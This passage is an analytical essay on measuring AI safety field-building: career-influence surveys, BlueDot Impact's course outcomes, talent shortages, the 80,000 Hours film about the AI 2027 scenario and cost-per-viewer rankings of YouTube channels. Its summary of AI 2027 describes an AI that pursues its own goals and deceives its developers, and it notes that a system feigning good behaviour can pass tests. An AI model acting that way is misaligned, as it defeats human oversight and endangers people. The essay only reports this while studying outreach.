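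Adding up the credit gives the wrong total in cases like Kidd's. If he needed both the group and the book, then giving each full credit would count his career twice. If either would have been enough, then taking away just one would have made no difference. A survey that records only the names of the two influences can't distinguish these cases. Some influences also make a career start sooner without otherwise changing it. Catherine Brewer, who makes grants in AI governance, thought that friends at Oxford had made her take AI safety seriously about six months sooner.

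Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, appears to be the Harvard student who came second in the 2022 distillation contest. In his account for Bergal, he credits a visit to Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and the students in Harvard's AI safety group, who kept encouraging him to apply for things. He doesn't mention the contest, and he shouldn't be counted as someone it brought in, because he was already meeting other students every week to discuss existential risk.

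These surveys also miss people who left the field or never joined it, so they can't show how often any influence leads to a career. Suppose ten respondents credit a video that 100,000 people watched, and ten credit a group with 100 members. Both have the same share of responses, but the group's members were a thousand times as likely to enter the field. The video could still be the better use of money if it was cheap enough.

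The shares also depend on where a survey recruits its respondents. Leaf's *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* reports on 63 British teenagers who had taken part in Leaf's programmes and had heard of effective altruism. The most common first or main sources from which they had heard of it were Leaf, another youth programme called Non-Trivial, and school, none of which is as prominent in the EA Survey.

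In a reply to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, the organiser of an early 2021 survey by AI Safety Support estimated from the timing of responses that half of the respondents had come from Miles's audience. If the survey had asked how people found the field, Miles would have looked far more important, but his share of the answers would mostly have reflected how well he had advertised the survey. A better survey would start from a complete list, such as everyone who applied to a training programme in a given year, including rejected applicants, and contact the same people again a few years later.

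### Recruiting for AI development

A more serious objection is that explaining AI risk may draw people into building the technology. Yudkowsky had spent two decades warning that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, could kill everyone. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said Yudkowsky had got him and many others interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

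Altman's remark is also a retrospective attribution, and he may have meant it partly to tease a critic. He also meant it as praise, adding that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. But Altman helped to found OpenAI and is well placed to know what influenced that decision. If the three careers count in Miles's favour, Altman's testimony should carry some weight too.

People have to believe that AI could become extremely powerful before they can worry about losing control of it, but that belief is also a reason to build it. AISafety.info listed this among the ways it could fail, since it might convince people of AI's power without convincing them that alignment is hard. Miles's stop-button video is less likely to have this effect because nearly all of it explains why the obvious fixes don't work. Evaluators could test an explainer for this problem by asking viewers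 separately how powerful they expect AI to become and how hard they think it will be to control.

One reply is that any damage is mostly in the past. Around 2010 a single introduction could matter a great deal to a company like DeepMind, but AI companies now attract staff with famous products and high salaries, and an explainer adds little to that. This is probably right about ordinary recruits, but it also weakens the case for explainers, since people now hear about the risks of AI from many other sources.

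Another reply is that people who join AI companies after learning about the risks may make the companies safer. Two of the nine people Bergal describes work on safety at leading AI developers, Nanda at Google DeepMind and Wu at OpenAI, and she presents both as successes. Some people in the field would disagree. One commenter on her post hoped that recent recruitment would produce few new employees for the companies, calling that "a plus not a minus". Such careers do good or harm depending on whether safety staff change what the companies build or mainly help them build faster.

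Bergal accepts that such work can do harm, for instance by misrepresenting ideas to broad audiences or by giving influence to people who make things worse, but her best guess is that the benefits have been much larger. She bases this on an overall assessment of what groups concerned with catastrophic risk have done, and her survey can't test it. The foundation included employees of AI companies, but it chose respondents for their work on catastrophic risks, so people who read Yudkowsky and then went to build AGI were unlikely to be among them.

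Researchers could look for those people by asking a random sample of technical staff at AI companies the four-influences question. Even a small share might matter. If 10% of 1,000 safety researchers and only 1% of 10,000 AI developers credited writing about AI risk, that would be 100 people in each group.

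## AI Safety Fundamentals: a reading list turned into a course

Surveys of how people came to AI safety mostly sample people who stayed in the field, but the organisers of a course can look up everyone who applied, because they have the applicants' names, career plans and usually a link to a CV. The organisers of AI Safety Fundamentals have published what its 2022 participants were doing about two years later.

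The course grew out of a reading group on technical papers that Jamie Bernardi ran in Cambridge. Newcomers couldn't follow the discussion and left, while the experienced members kept explaining the same basic ideas. Dewi Erwan, who later became Bernardi's co-founder, worked on a curriculum for beginners with Richard Ngo, who was then a PhD student at Cambridge and had written for the Alignment Newsletter.

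For *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021), Ngo chose existing texts, cut the longer ones down to the useful sections and put them in order, so that beginners didn't have to find out what was worth reading. The curriculum gives a reading time for each text, such as 15 minutes for Nate Soares's "Four background claims" and 20 for three sections of Ngo's own "AGI safety from first principles". Participants discussed the readings in small groups with a facilitator and then did a project of their own.

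The organisers founded a non-profit, BlueDot Impact, in August 2022 to run the courses. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, published in May 2024, describes the early version as a static list of resources with a few open-ended discussion prompts. The organisers didn't know who had done the readings or, in most cases, who had attended. They also struggled to find enough facilitators. BlueDot later recruited people to lead groups as a regular job, added exercises before each session and built software to record attendance.

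By 2026 the single course had become several, which BlueDot Impact offers free and online, in groups of about eight, over five days or five weeks. Most people start with *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course, and those with some technical knowledge can go on to a 30-hour course on safety techniques. The project is now a separate 30-hour course with a mentor. In the last unit of *AGI Strategy*, participants are asked to choose a focus and make a plan, so the course now explains the subject and also prepares people to act.

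### Completion and learning

The course's completion rate depends on how completion is defined. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, gives an average drop-out rate of 17% for that round, but only 36% of participants submitted a project. Adam Jones, who worked on the course at BlueDot, reported in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that half of the participants in the following round submitted a project, up from 17% in February 2023, and that 67% attended the eighth session.

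BlueDot rated 56% of the June projects as high-quality, compared with 42% in March. Participants had better templates and clearer examples in June, which may have helped. But BlueDot also formally hired judges for the first time in June, so some of the improvement could come from a change in marking.

Evidence on learning is less precise. Jones thought participants learned about alignment techniques very well. In interviews, most could recall the gist of the main ones, and he got a similar impression from facilitators, projects and written exercises. He was less satisfied with their understanding of catastrophic risks, which was often poor. The course included comprehension questions, but participants graded their own answers, and Jones gives no scores from before and after the course. A ten-minute test in the first and last sessions would at least allow that comparison.

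### The 2022 participants

In 2022 the course received 450 applications and made 342 offers. Two years later, BlueDot Impact looked up each of the 342 people online and sent them a survey. It reports that 18 were working on AI safety when it accepted them and that 123 were working on it roughly full-time by 2024. The 123 are 36% of everyone offered a place, including any who never turned up (BlueDot gives 37%).

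BlueDot doesn't say how many people answered the survey, but it could also count non-respondents using their LinkedIn pages and personal websites, so the 36% isn't limited to people keen enough to reply. BlueDot looked for "signs of AI safety-motivated work" but doesn't list which jobs qualified, so it's unclear whether it counted, for example, a software engineer who joined an AI company because of safety but works on something else. It may also have missed people who do relevant work but don't write about it online.

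Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already told BlueDot that they wanted to work in AI safety. BlueDot says the course helped them find suitable roles sooner and do better in them, but doesn't say how much sooner. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no career plan. BlueDot compared their original plans with their later actions and survey answers. It judged that most of them would not have entered the field without the course, but it counted all 20 in its conclusion.

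The judgement is plausible for some of them, but a person's plans in January 2022 are a poor guide to what they would have done by 2024. ChatGPT was released in between, and the field was hiring. By rough estimates, organisations working on AI safety grew from 400 full-time-equivalent staff in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. (The 2025 count lists one organisation twice and omits many academics.) The 105 people from one course would equal 15% of that growth. Either BlueDot's definition covers many jobs that the count leaves out, or the course attracted a large share of the people who were about to enter the field.

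### How many would have entered anyway

Leaving out the 18 who already worked in AI safety, 105 of 324 people entered the field, or 32%. At about £440 for each of the 342 places, the course cost roughly £150,000. If 25% of the 324 would have entered within the same two years without the course, then 81 of the 105 would have come anyway and the course added 24. The result changes a lot with that assumption:

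| Share who would have entered anyway | Entrants the course added | Cost per added entrant |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | £3,800 |
| 25% | 24 | £6,300 |
| 30% | 8 | £19,000 |

BlueDot's estimate of 20 added entrants assumes that 26% would have entered anyway. Even at £19,000, the course would be cheap if the entrants did useful work for several years, so not knowing the exact share doesn't necessarily make it a bad use of money. The larger danger is that the true share is 32%, in which case the course added nobody.

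The calculation also leaves out the benefit of people entering the field sooner because of the course. If the 81 entered six months earlier on average, the course added about 40 years of work, as much as eight extra entrants working five years each. BlueDot could estimate this by asking participants when they first applied for jobs in the field and comparing the dates with those of similar people who didn't take the course.

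BlueDot Impact's current figures are harder to interpret. It advertises that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months" and that it has more than 10,000 alumni, but it doesn't define an impactful role. If the 25% applied to all of those alumni, it would mean at least 2,500 people, yet BlueDot says on the same page that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. The percentage may refer only to recent graduates, or to a much wider range of jobs, including biosecurity. The number of alumni is also unclear, because BlueDot says on another page that it has trained "over 5,000".

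Selection is also likely to raise the 25%. BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI Strategy course right for you?* advises applicants to ask themselves whether they will act on the course within six months. People who can honestly answer yes are more likely to change jobs in that time whether or not they get a place. BlueDot now also gives career grants of $20,000 to $200,000, so when a graduate leaves a job to work on safety, the grant may have influenced the move more than the readings did.

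### Comparison with rejected applicants

The most obvious check is to see what happened to people who applied and didn't get in. BlueDot could have searched online for the 108 applicants who received no offer in 2022, as it did for the others, but it has published no such comparison. The nearest thing is Jones's spot-check of a few rejected applicants from March 2024. Some had since entered AI safety or were seriously trying to, and he concluded that BlueDot probably should have accepted them. This also means that some people entered the field without the course, but he doesn't say how many applicants he looked up.

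Other programmes have published no better evidence of their effects. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 of them, including BlueDot and MATS, the research training programme. None had published results from a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. One was MATS, at 46%. In its survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters sees them as the most likely to have gone into research without the programme, though they may also have been willing to take part unpaid because they expected to gain a lot from it.

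Comparing all accepted applicants with all rejected ones would make the programme look more effective than it is, since it tries to pick the people most likely to succeed. Thomas-Walters therefore proposes comparing those who scored just above the cut-off with those who scored just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. If a programme admits everyone who scores 70 or more, applicants with 69 and 71 should be nearly alike, and a jump in later career outcomes at 70 would be evidence that the programme caused it.

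BlueDot's scores look imprecise enough for this to work. In the March 2024 round, 14% of the participants it had rated "strong yes" produced a high-quality project, compared with 12% of the others, and 28% had high attendance, compared with 30%. The scores did predict facilitators' recommendations, which went to 11% of the "strong yes" group and 5% of the others. But all of these people had been admitted, so the figures are weak evidence about the applicants BlueDot rejected.

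The method needs many applicants near the cut-off. Even following up all 108 people rejected in 2022 would have measured their rate of entry only to within about 8 percentage points, which is too imprecise to distinguish the rows of the table. Smaller programmes would have to pool their data. They would also need applicants' consent, or another lawful basis for using selection scores in research.

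An organiser from ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, raised a different problem. The organiser said that a group of 15 exists mainly for the best three, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that a comparison around fifteenth place would never measure the effect on those three. When another reader raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither the organiser nor Thomas-Walters has data on this, but a funder could still use a result at the cut-off to decide whether to pay for more places.

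### Admission by lottery

A lottery would avoid the need to find a cut-off. BlueDot could admit the clearly strong applicants, reject the clearly unsuitable ones, and draw lots among the rest. The losers would on average be just as interested as the winners, so comparing the two groups would avoid a problem Bernardi raised in 2024. He wrote that organisers will never know the counterfactual because people take the course when they are already interested, which is true of a survey of participants.

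A lottery is also far more practical for a course than for an article or a video. An article's author usually doesn't know who read it, can't contact them later and can't stop the comparison group from reading it. An article or video is also likely to have a much smaller effect on each person, so a trial needs more people. The hypothetical video described earlier would have needed roughly 700,000 in each group. If a course raises the rate of entry from 25% to 32%, as in the middle row of the table, about 600 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. BlueDot trains enough people to reach that number over several rounds.

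None of the 17 programmes in the audit has published such a trial. In the discussion, Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that every cohort counts if advanced AI is only a few years away, and that a random draw could waste its best mentors' time. The mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and they might leave if MATS assigned people to them. The objection is serious for MATS but hardly applies to an online course where one facilitator leads eight beginners. In March 2024, a quarter of BlueDot's participants had been rated "neutral" at application, and they made up a fifth of those it later considered strong. BlueDot would have lost little by choosing among neutral applicants at random.

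If BlueDot admitted applicants by lottery, those who lost could still read the syllabus, which is public. Comparing them with the people admitted would therefore measure what the groups, deadlines and contacts add to the readings, and the course could show a benefit even if the readings changed nobody's mind. To test the explanations, BlueDot would have to give different groups different texts and compare what they understood.

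### Whether the field needs more entrants

All of this assumes that an additional entrant is useful, but even a small field can have more applicants than it can employ. People who recruit for AI safety often point to the field's small size, and Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggests that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

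Research programmes already turn most applicants away. MATS offered places to about 120 of its roughly 2,200 applicants (5%) for summer 2026, while the 2022 alignment course offered places to 76%. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but still expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish such programmes in 2026. That is about twice the staff in the 2025 count, though some people do more than one fellowship.

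Acceptance rates overstate how hard it is to get into at least one programme. If the same 1,000 people apply to five programmes with 40 places each, every programme accepts 4%, but up to 20% of the people get a place. Acceptance rates also don't show how many applicants could do the work.

Employers' accounts are more informative. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers, so even organisations with money for more staff hire people who need little supervision. Kidd likewise said strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows.

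On this account, another capable beginner may add very little. If a research job already has dozens of qualified applicants, a course graduate who gets it displaces someone almost as good. Some of what programmes provide may mainly help people compete with each other for the same jobs. In the 2025 alumni survey that MATS reports, 32 people credited the programme with improving their skills, but 30 named a stronger CV and 21 a reference from their mentor. References do help employers find good people faster, which is useful when senior staff have little time for hiring.

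Language models may worsen the shortage of junior posts. Teichman's interviewees said experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it. They expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. The interviewees can see how their own teams are changing, but Teichman told a reader who asked that MATS hadn't formally checked how accurate the forecasts in its similar 2024 report were.

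### The case for better-prepared and more senior entrants

Żurek also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. This is hard to explain if mentors and places are the only constraint. Either suitable applicants are scarce, or the programmes set their standards too high and miss good people. Both may be true, since reviewers with thousands of applications to read have little time for each one.

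The shortage is clearer outside research. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an event announcement, says the field's biggest bottleneck is a lack of programme managers, operations staff and founders. It says research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract only a few. Żurek heard that general roles can draw hundreds of applications, almost none of which meet the organisation's expectations. She also reports shortages of grantmakers, information security specialists and policy staff who understand the technology.

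New entrants can also create jobs for others. According to Żurek, MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 had founded an AI safety organisation. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. If a few entrants start organisations that hire dozens of people, entrants could be valuable on average even if most of them displace another applicant. But new organisations also need senior staff, so they don't end the shortage of supervisors, at least in the short term.

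Recruiting older people isn't simple either. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were making substantial efforts to join the field, so at least some senior people want to enter. Employers filling senior operations jobs want both experience and a commitment to the mission, but Żurek says they mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who don't share the mission.

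A course could help experienced professionals most, because someone with 15 years in management or security may lack only the context, which takes weeks to learn. A course can't give students that experience. Encouragingly, professionals attended an average of 7.6 BlueDot sessions in March 2024, compared with 5.9 for undergraduates. Jones planned to keep giving professionals priority.

Most of the evidence on shortages comes from organisations that train people or want to hire them, and both benefit from a larger pool of applicants. Thomas-Walters suggests checking how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise them, and how many people apply for each hire. Employers could also record whom they would have hired instead of each course graduate. If those candidates were usually just as good, the 24 entrants in the table enlarged the field by fewer than 24 people.

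## The 80,000 Hours film about the AI 2027 scenario

On 9 July 2025 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours released Aric Floyd's *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a film about the AI 2027 scenario. The team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, and by December the film had 8.9 million. People who make YouTube films usually can't follow up with their audience two years later, the way BlueDot did with its participants.

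The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025. The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. It is a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI agents to speed up AI research. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a system that writes code better than the best human engineers. A later system outperforms every human at AI research, has goals of its own and deceives the staff. After someone leaks evidence of this, a committee of ten votes on whether to keep using the system. In one ending they keep using it, and humanity dies out. In the other they shut it down and build safer systems, which leaves the ten of them controlling most of the world's resources.

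By then 80,000 Hours had narrowed its main focus to helping people work on the transition to AGI. Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd's *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* (2025), the post that launched the channel, says the film was meant to convey that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is plausible, might come soon, might largely determine how the coming decades go, and is not on track to go well. 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) recommends the film to people considering a career in reducing AI risk and says it is time for the broader public to join the conversation.

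### Cost and audience

*Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) compares this film with a second one, released in October 2025, about the incident when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The last three rows of the table apply Messinger's suggested discount for comparing an hour of watching with an hour of reading the 80,000 Hours website.

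| | AI 2027 film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Watch hours | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the film viewed | 29% | 35% |
| Reported cost per watch hour | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Cost per equivalent reading hour, if a watch hour is worth 1/3 | $0.34 | $1.17 |
| The same, if it is worth 1/30 | $3.40 | $11.70 |
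| The same, if it is worth 1/300 | $34 | $117 |

About $50,000 of the first film's cost was direct spending. The other $110,000 was for roughly 450 hours of staff time, or $244 an hour, a rate that probably includes overheads or the value of other work the staff could have done. If staff time were counted at $60 an hour, each watch hour would have cost about half as much. For the second film, Messinger assumed the same number of staff hours without asking people again, so its total cost is a rougher estimate.

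The two films cost nearly the same, but the second cost more per hour of viewing because fewer people watched it. It had been out for three months less, but views of both had slowed by December. Much of the difference may be due to the subject. Messinger notes that the BBC World Service's film about AI 2027 was also unusually successful, and that one by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan did 8.1 times as well as her average. Some people who watched the 80,000 Hours film would otherwise have watched another about the same scenario, so counting its whole audience overstates its counterfactual effect.

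The film cost 11 cents per watch hour, a result nobody could have planned for. If it had drawn the expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, with the same average watch time, each watch hour would have cost between $20 and $68. That might still have been acceptable, because the first film of a new channel is partly an investment in later ones. But a funder estimating what the next film will achieve should not assume another success on this scale. Across both films, a watch hour cost about 18 cents.

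### The value of a watch hour

An hour of watching YouTube may do less for someone than an hour of reading careers advice. Messinger argues that viewers are much less likely to belong to the audience 80,000 Hours wants and are probably less engaged. She adds, in the film's favour, that people who come across it are less likely to have found the organisation otherwise. She thinks a watch hour could reasonably be worth between a third and one three-hundredth of a reading hour.

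This makes the first film's 1.4 million hours equivalent to between 4,700 and 467,000 hours of reading. Messinger writes that even at 1/300 the cost is towards the lower end of what 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile in its other programmes, but she doesn't give those programmes' costs. It is unclear whether she meant this to cover the second film, at $117.

The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows who watched. Suppose an hour of viewing is worth as much as an hour of reading if the viewer belongs to the target audience, and nothing otherwise. Then a value of 1/3 means that a third of the hours came from the target audience, and a value of 1/300 means that one hour in 300 did. A survey of 300 randomly chosen viewers would easily distinguish these values, but a random sample would be hard to get because viewers would choose whether to answer. The launch post linked to a feedback form,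 but the post appeared on forums whose readers already knew a lot about AI risk.

Even if 80,000 Hours knew exactly how much reading an hour of watching is worth, it would still need to know what an hour of reading its website achieves to judge whether $34 is a good price.

### What viewers did next

Messinger wrote that the team had no good data on who was watching or whether the films changed behaviour. The team wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned but wasn't sure what. *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, the launch post for the second film, had already said that working out the value of each view was future work.

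A reader who works in animal advocacy asked what the team was evaluating the films for. The reader said the existing figures were fine if the aim was awareness, but if it was public discussion or contact with politicians, the films should ask viewers for those things and the team should count them. The question mattered to the reader because some funders want more animal welfare documentaries without clear evidence that they are cost-effective. On 5 January 2026 Messinger replied that the reader was basically right, that the team had no end metric yet, and that she hoped to have more clarity within a quarter or two.

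80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025 reports the video team's view counts, plans and new staff, but does not link the films to applications for careers advice. Visits to the organisation's website fell, which the update attributes mainly to a cut in marketing. Any traffic from the films was therefore too small to make up for the cut, although visits might have fallen further without them.

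Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, is more positive. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, he says that the massive coverage of AI 2027 "definitely shifted the vibes". This is one person's impression of all the coverage, including the original report, which US Vice President JD Vance says he has read.

80,000 Hours could look for an effect on careers in two ways. It recently surveyed 91 organisations about its job board and learned of about 181 new placements, and it could ask those people what prompted them to look for a job, although their recollections may be unreliable. It could also check whether applications for careers advice jumped in the weeks after the film's release on 9 July 2025, using records it presumably already has. If they did, and nothing else of note happened in those weeks, the film would be the most likely cause.

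The video team already runs A/B tests to increase clicks. According to *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*, each film gets dozens of thumbnails. The team generally runs each test for about six hours. A similar test of two web pages, counting how many visitors to each apply for advice, would measure something closer to the organisation's purpose.

One reader of the launch post worried that the film was sending viewers to jobs at AI companies. The reader followed the film's link to careers and then jobs, found that three of the top five vacancies were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and estimated that tens of thousands of viewers would follow the same links. That estimate assumes that 1% of viewers consider changing career, which nobody has measured. The objection is a more specific version of the worry that explainers recruit people for AI development. The reader suggested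 sending people to those jobs through the organisation's article on whether to work at AI companies, so that inexperienced viewers would at least see the arguments first. A member of the job board's staff replied that their policy is not to post jobs at these companies that advance AI capabilities, and that they aim to list only work that can contribute to safety.

### Missing caveats

A critic on the EA Forum thought the film left out several caveats about the forecast. The forecast depends heavily on its authors' guesses, and some credible critics say that the model's structure largely determines the result, whatever the data. The forecast also extrapolates from a graph by the research organisation METR that shows the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and several writers consider the graph unfit for this use.

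The film does have caveats. In the machine transcript in Coconote's *AI 2027 Scenario Overview*, the narrator says that events are very unlikely to happen exactly as *AI 2027* depicts them and that the scenario "is not prophecy". One expert says the easy success of alignment in the better ending looks like a fantasy story. Another expects AGI to take at least a decade and probably much longer, and a third guesses 2031. These remarks show viewers that experts disagree about the dates but don't explain how *AI 2027* arrived at its own, so the critic is right about the more important omission.

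The caveats also come late, about three-quarters of the way through the transcript and after both endings. The average view covered only 29% of the film. If people watched from the beginning, at most about 39% of views reached the caveats, and the true share must be lower because people who left earlier also watched part of the film. Far more people will have seen the opening, where the narrator calls the report "thoroughly researched" and says Kokotajlo is known for being "very early and very right".

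After the experts have spoken, the narrator says that none of them questions whether we are headed for a "wild future", but these are a handful of people the team chose. The critic points to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% of respondents thought existing approaches were unlikely or very unlikely to scale up to AGI. Someone with that view could still expect a wild future if they also expected new approaches, but the view is hard to reconcile with the narrator's conclusion that it looks as if "there is no grand discovery" left to make on the way to AGI.

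Viewers could also easily miss the difference between the most likely year for an event and the year by which it has a 50% chance of having happened. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published within days of the scenario, says that nobody associated with the scenario seems to expect things to go as fast as it depicts. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, a 5% chance of arriving earlier, and less than a 15% chance of arriving in each later year. Then 2027 is the most likely single year, but there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives after 2027.

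Expert opinion has shifted considerably since the film came out. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls recording a video early in the year about why so many experts expected AGI later than they had a year before. By the time he published it, opinion was already shifting back toward earlier dates, and evidence of faster progress has accumulated since. It is too early to judge the scenario's central prediction, because its superhuman coder isn't due until March 2027, but the recent evidence makes the film harder to dismiss as speculation. Still, people who remember only "2027" can't tell which developments should make them more or less worried. An explanation of how the forecast was made would have helped them judge.

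### Story and argument

Messinger and Floyd chose AI 2027 because it gave people a reason to watch even if they didn't know or trust 80,000 Hours. They thought a film called something like "Why AI might pose an existential risk" might depend more on existing trust. In the retrospective, Messinger adds that a story keeps people watching. The team now prefers to look for stories to which it can attach technical points rather than make pure explainers.

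A reader of the launch post had the opposite intuition, that a specific set of predictions should need more trust than an abstract model, because someone presenting a model can state its assumptions and the alternatives for the audience to judge. The disagreement is partly about two kinds of trust. A good story gives people a reason to spend half an hour listening to a stranger, but not a reason to believe what the stranger says. The audience figures support Messinger and Floyd on the first kind of trust but aren't evidence about the second.

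A detailed story can also seem more probable than it is. In the film, one of the scenario's authors says they wrote the first ending by asking at each step what would most plausibly happen next. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true, though it may still be the best single guess. The film's four main points don't depend on most of these details, but a viewer who finds one step absurd may reject the points too.

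Matt Reardon's criticism, as Messinger summarises it, was mostly that the first film doesn't make an argument, and he thought the second did better. That criticism is somewhat too harsh. The narrator interrupts the story to explain how AI that improves AI research could accelerate progress. The film also explains why training might produce goals that nobody intended. Developers select for good behaviour, and a system that only pretends to behave well can pass the same tests. But some of the researchers Gates interviewed expected developers to fix such problems or catch them in testing. The film shows what it would look like if developers tried and failed, but it doesn't give a reason to expect them to fail.

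Most of the reported reactions describe how the film made people feel. Someone who had already read AI 2027 replied to Messinger and Floyd's LessWrong post that the film had made them more emotional than the text did. Another person had avoided the scenario to protect their mental health and found the film approachable. A third felt dread that there was nothing they could do, and asked for practical steps in later films. One critic showed the film to acquaintances, who dismissed the channel as more AI hype and doom. On YouTube, 97.3% of the ratings were likes, although some commenters complained of speculation and fear-mongering. Messinger lists these complaints in the retrospective but doesn't answer them there.

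The team's third film, about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes closer to a reply. When it came out in 2026, the team said that the first two films had approached their main message without stating it, and that they wanted to present at least one full argument for existential risk from loss of control. The team kept a fictional scenario, added interviews with people who held a range of views on the book, and said where the team itself disagreed with the book. They also built a new web page to make viewers' next steps clearer.

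The same makers have produced a story-led film and an argument-led one, so a researcher could use the two to test the disagreement. Several hundred people would watch one of the films, assigned at random, and another group would watch something unrelated. A week later, they would all explain in their own words why an AI system might escape human control, give the best objection they could think of, and say how likely they thought such an escape was. The films also differ in subject and date, so it would be cleaner to compare two cuts of the same film, one with the argument and one without.

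## Ranking YouTube channels by viewer-minutes per dollar

Messinger compared two films by one team, but donors also want to know whether another channel would do more with their money. On 5 September 2025, Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos about AI safety, asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* whether anyone published such comparisons. GiveWell ranks health charities by how much good each dollar does and publishes its calculations. Austin Chen of Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, replied that Manifund would probably publish very rudimentary results soon. Within days Manifund had ranked about ten video channels and podcasts, including Trazzi's.

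Chen did the work with Marcus Abramovitch, who helps decide where Manifund's money goes. Manifund had already funded AI safety videos and was considering a fellowship for people who make them, so Chen wanted better estimates of what the videos achieved. He had good reason to want the estimates to be accurate, though he also had some interest in their being high.

### The formula

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch measured each channel in quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM). A viewer-minute is one minute of video watched by one person.

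QAVM = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Dividing the result by the channel's cost gives QAVM per dollar. The last three factors are scores:

- Qa is the quality of the audience. A person chosen at random from the whole world scores 1, and people with more influence, resources or talent score higher. Normal scores run from 0.1 to 100.
- Qf is the fidelity of the message, meaning how well the video conveys it and how important it is. The average Robert Miles video is the reference and scores 1. If an evaluator would trade four minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, the other video scores 0.25. Normal scores run from 0.01 to 10.
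- Qm is the alignment of the message with the evaluator's own values. It runs from −1, for the opposite of what the evaluator wants viewers to hear, to 1, for exactly what the evaluator wants.

Abramovitch chose the scores after watching a lot of the videos and talking to Chen and others. He called Qm perhaps the most subjective of the three and invited readers to copy the spreadsheet and enter their own values.

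The audience score has almost no upper limit. Abramovitch suggested it might reach a billion for a video watched only by the President of the United States. One minute of the President's time would then count for nearly twice as much as all the time people had spent watching Miles's channel. The other two scores overlap, because an evaluator who decides how many minutes of one video to trade for another has probably already considered whether the message is good.

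To estimate viewer-minutes, Abramovitch wrote a script to collect the views and length of every video on a channel, and assumed that the average view covered 33% of the video. When creators sent their own data, he used that instead. He included the market value of unpaid work in the costs and subtracted any income from advertisements and sponsors.

### Miles's channel as an example

The script gave Miles 31.6 million viewer-minutes, or 31.6 per dollar at an assumed cost of $1 million. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a score of 12, mainly because many people had named him as their favourite and a few credited him with their careers. Miles's fidelity score is 1 by definition, and his total score of 12 implies that his alignment score is also 1. Multiplying 31.6 by 12 gives about 379 QAVM per dollar, somewhat above the 150 to 300 that Abramovitch reported for good channels.

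Miles then corrected the inputs in the discussion of the article's EA Forum version, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. His channel's records showed 46.4 million viewer-minutes, which means that people had watched about 48% of each video rather than 33%. His Computerphile videos about AI, which the ranking had left out, added an estimated 97.3 million. He also doubted that he had received close to $1 million, and an AI research tool he consulted estimated the total at about $300,000. Chen replied that the $1 million was probably meant to include income Miles had given up to make videos.

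| Viewer-minutes | Cost | Viewer-minutes per dollar | QAVM per dollar, with a score of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.6 million (script) | $1 million | 32 | 379 |
| 46.4 million (channel records) | $1 million | 46 | 557 |
| 46.4 million | $300,000 | 155 | 1,856 |
| 143.7 million (with Computerphile) | $1 million | 144 | 1,724 |
| 143.7 million | $300,000 | 479 | 5,747 |

The estimate in the last row is 15 times the one in the first, though every row uses the same quality scores. The last estimate is too high because its $300,000 cost leaves out Miles's unpaid work, and neither cost figure includes what Computerphile spent. The second row is probably the fairest for his own channel, though its $1 million cost is still a guess.

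### Buying attention instead

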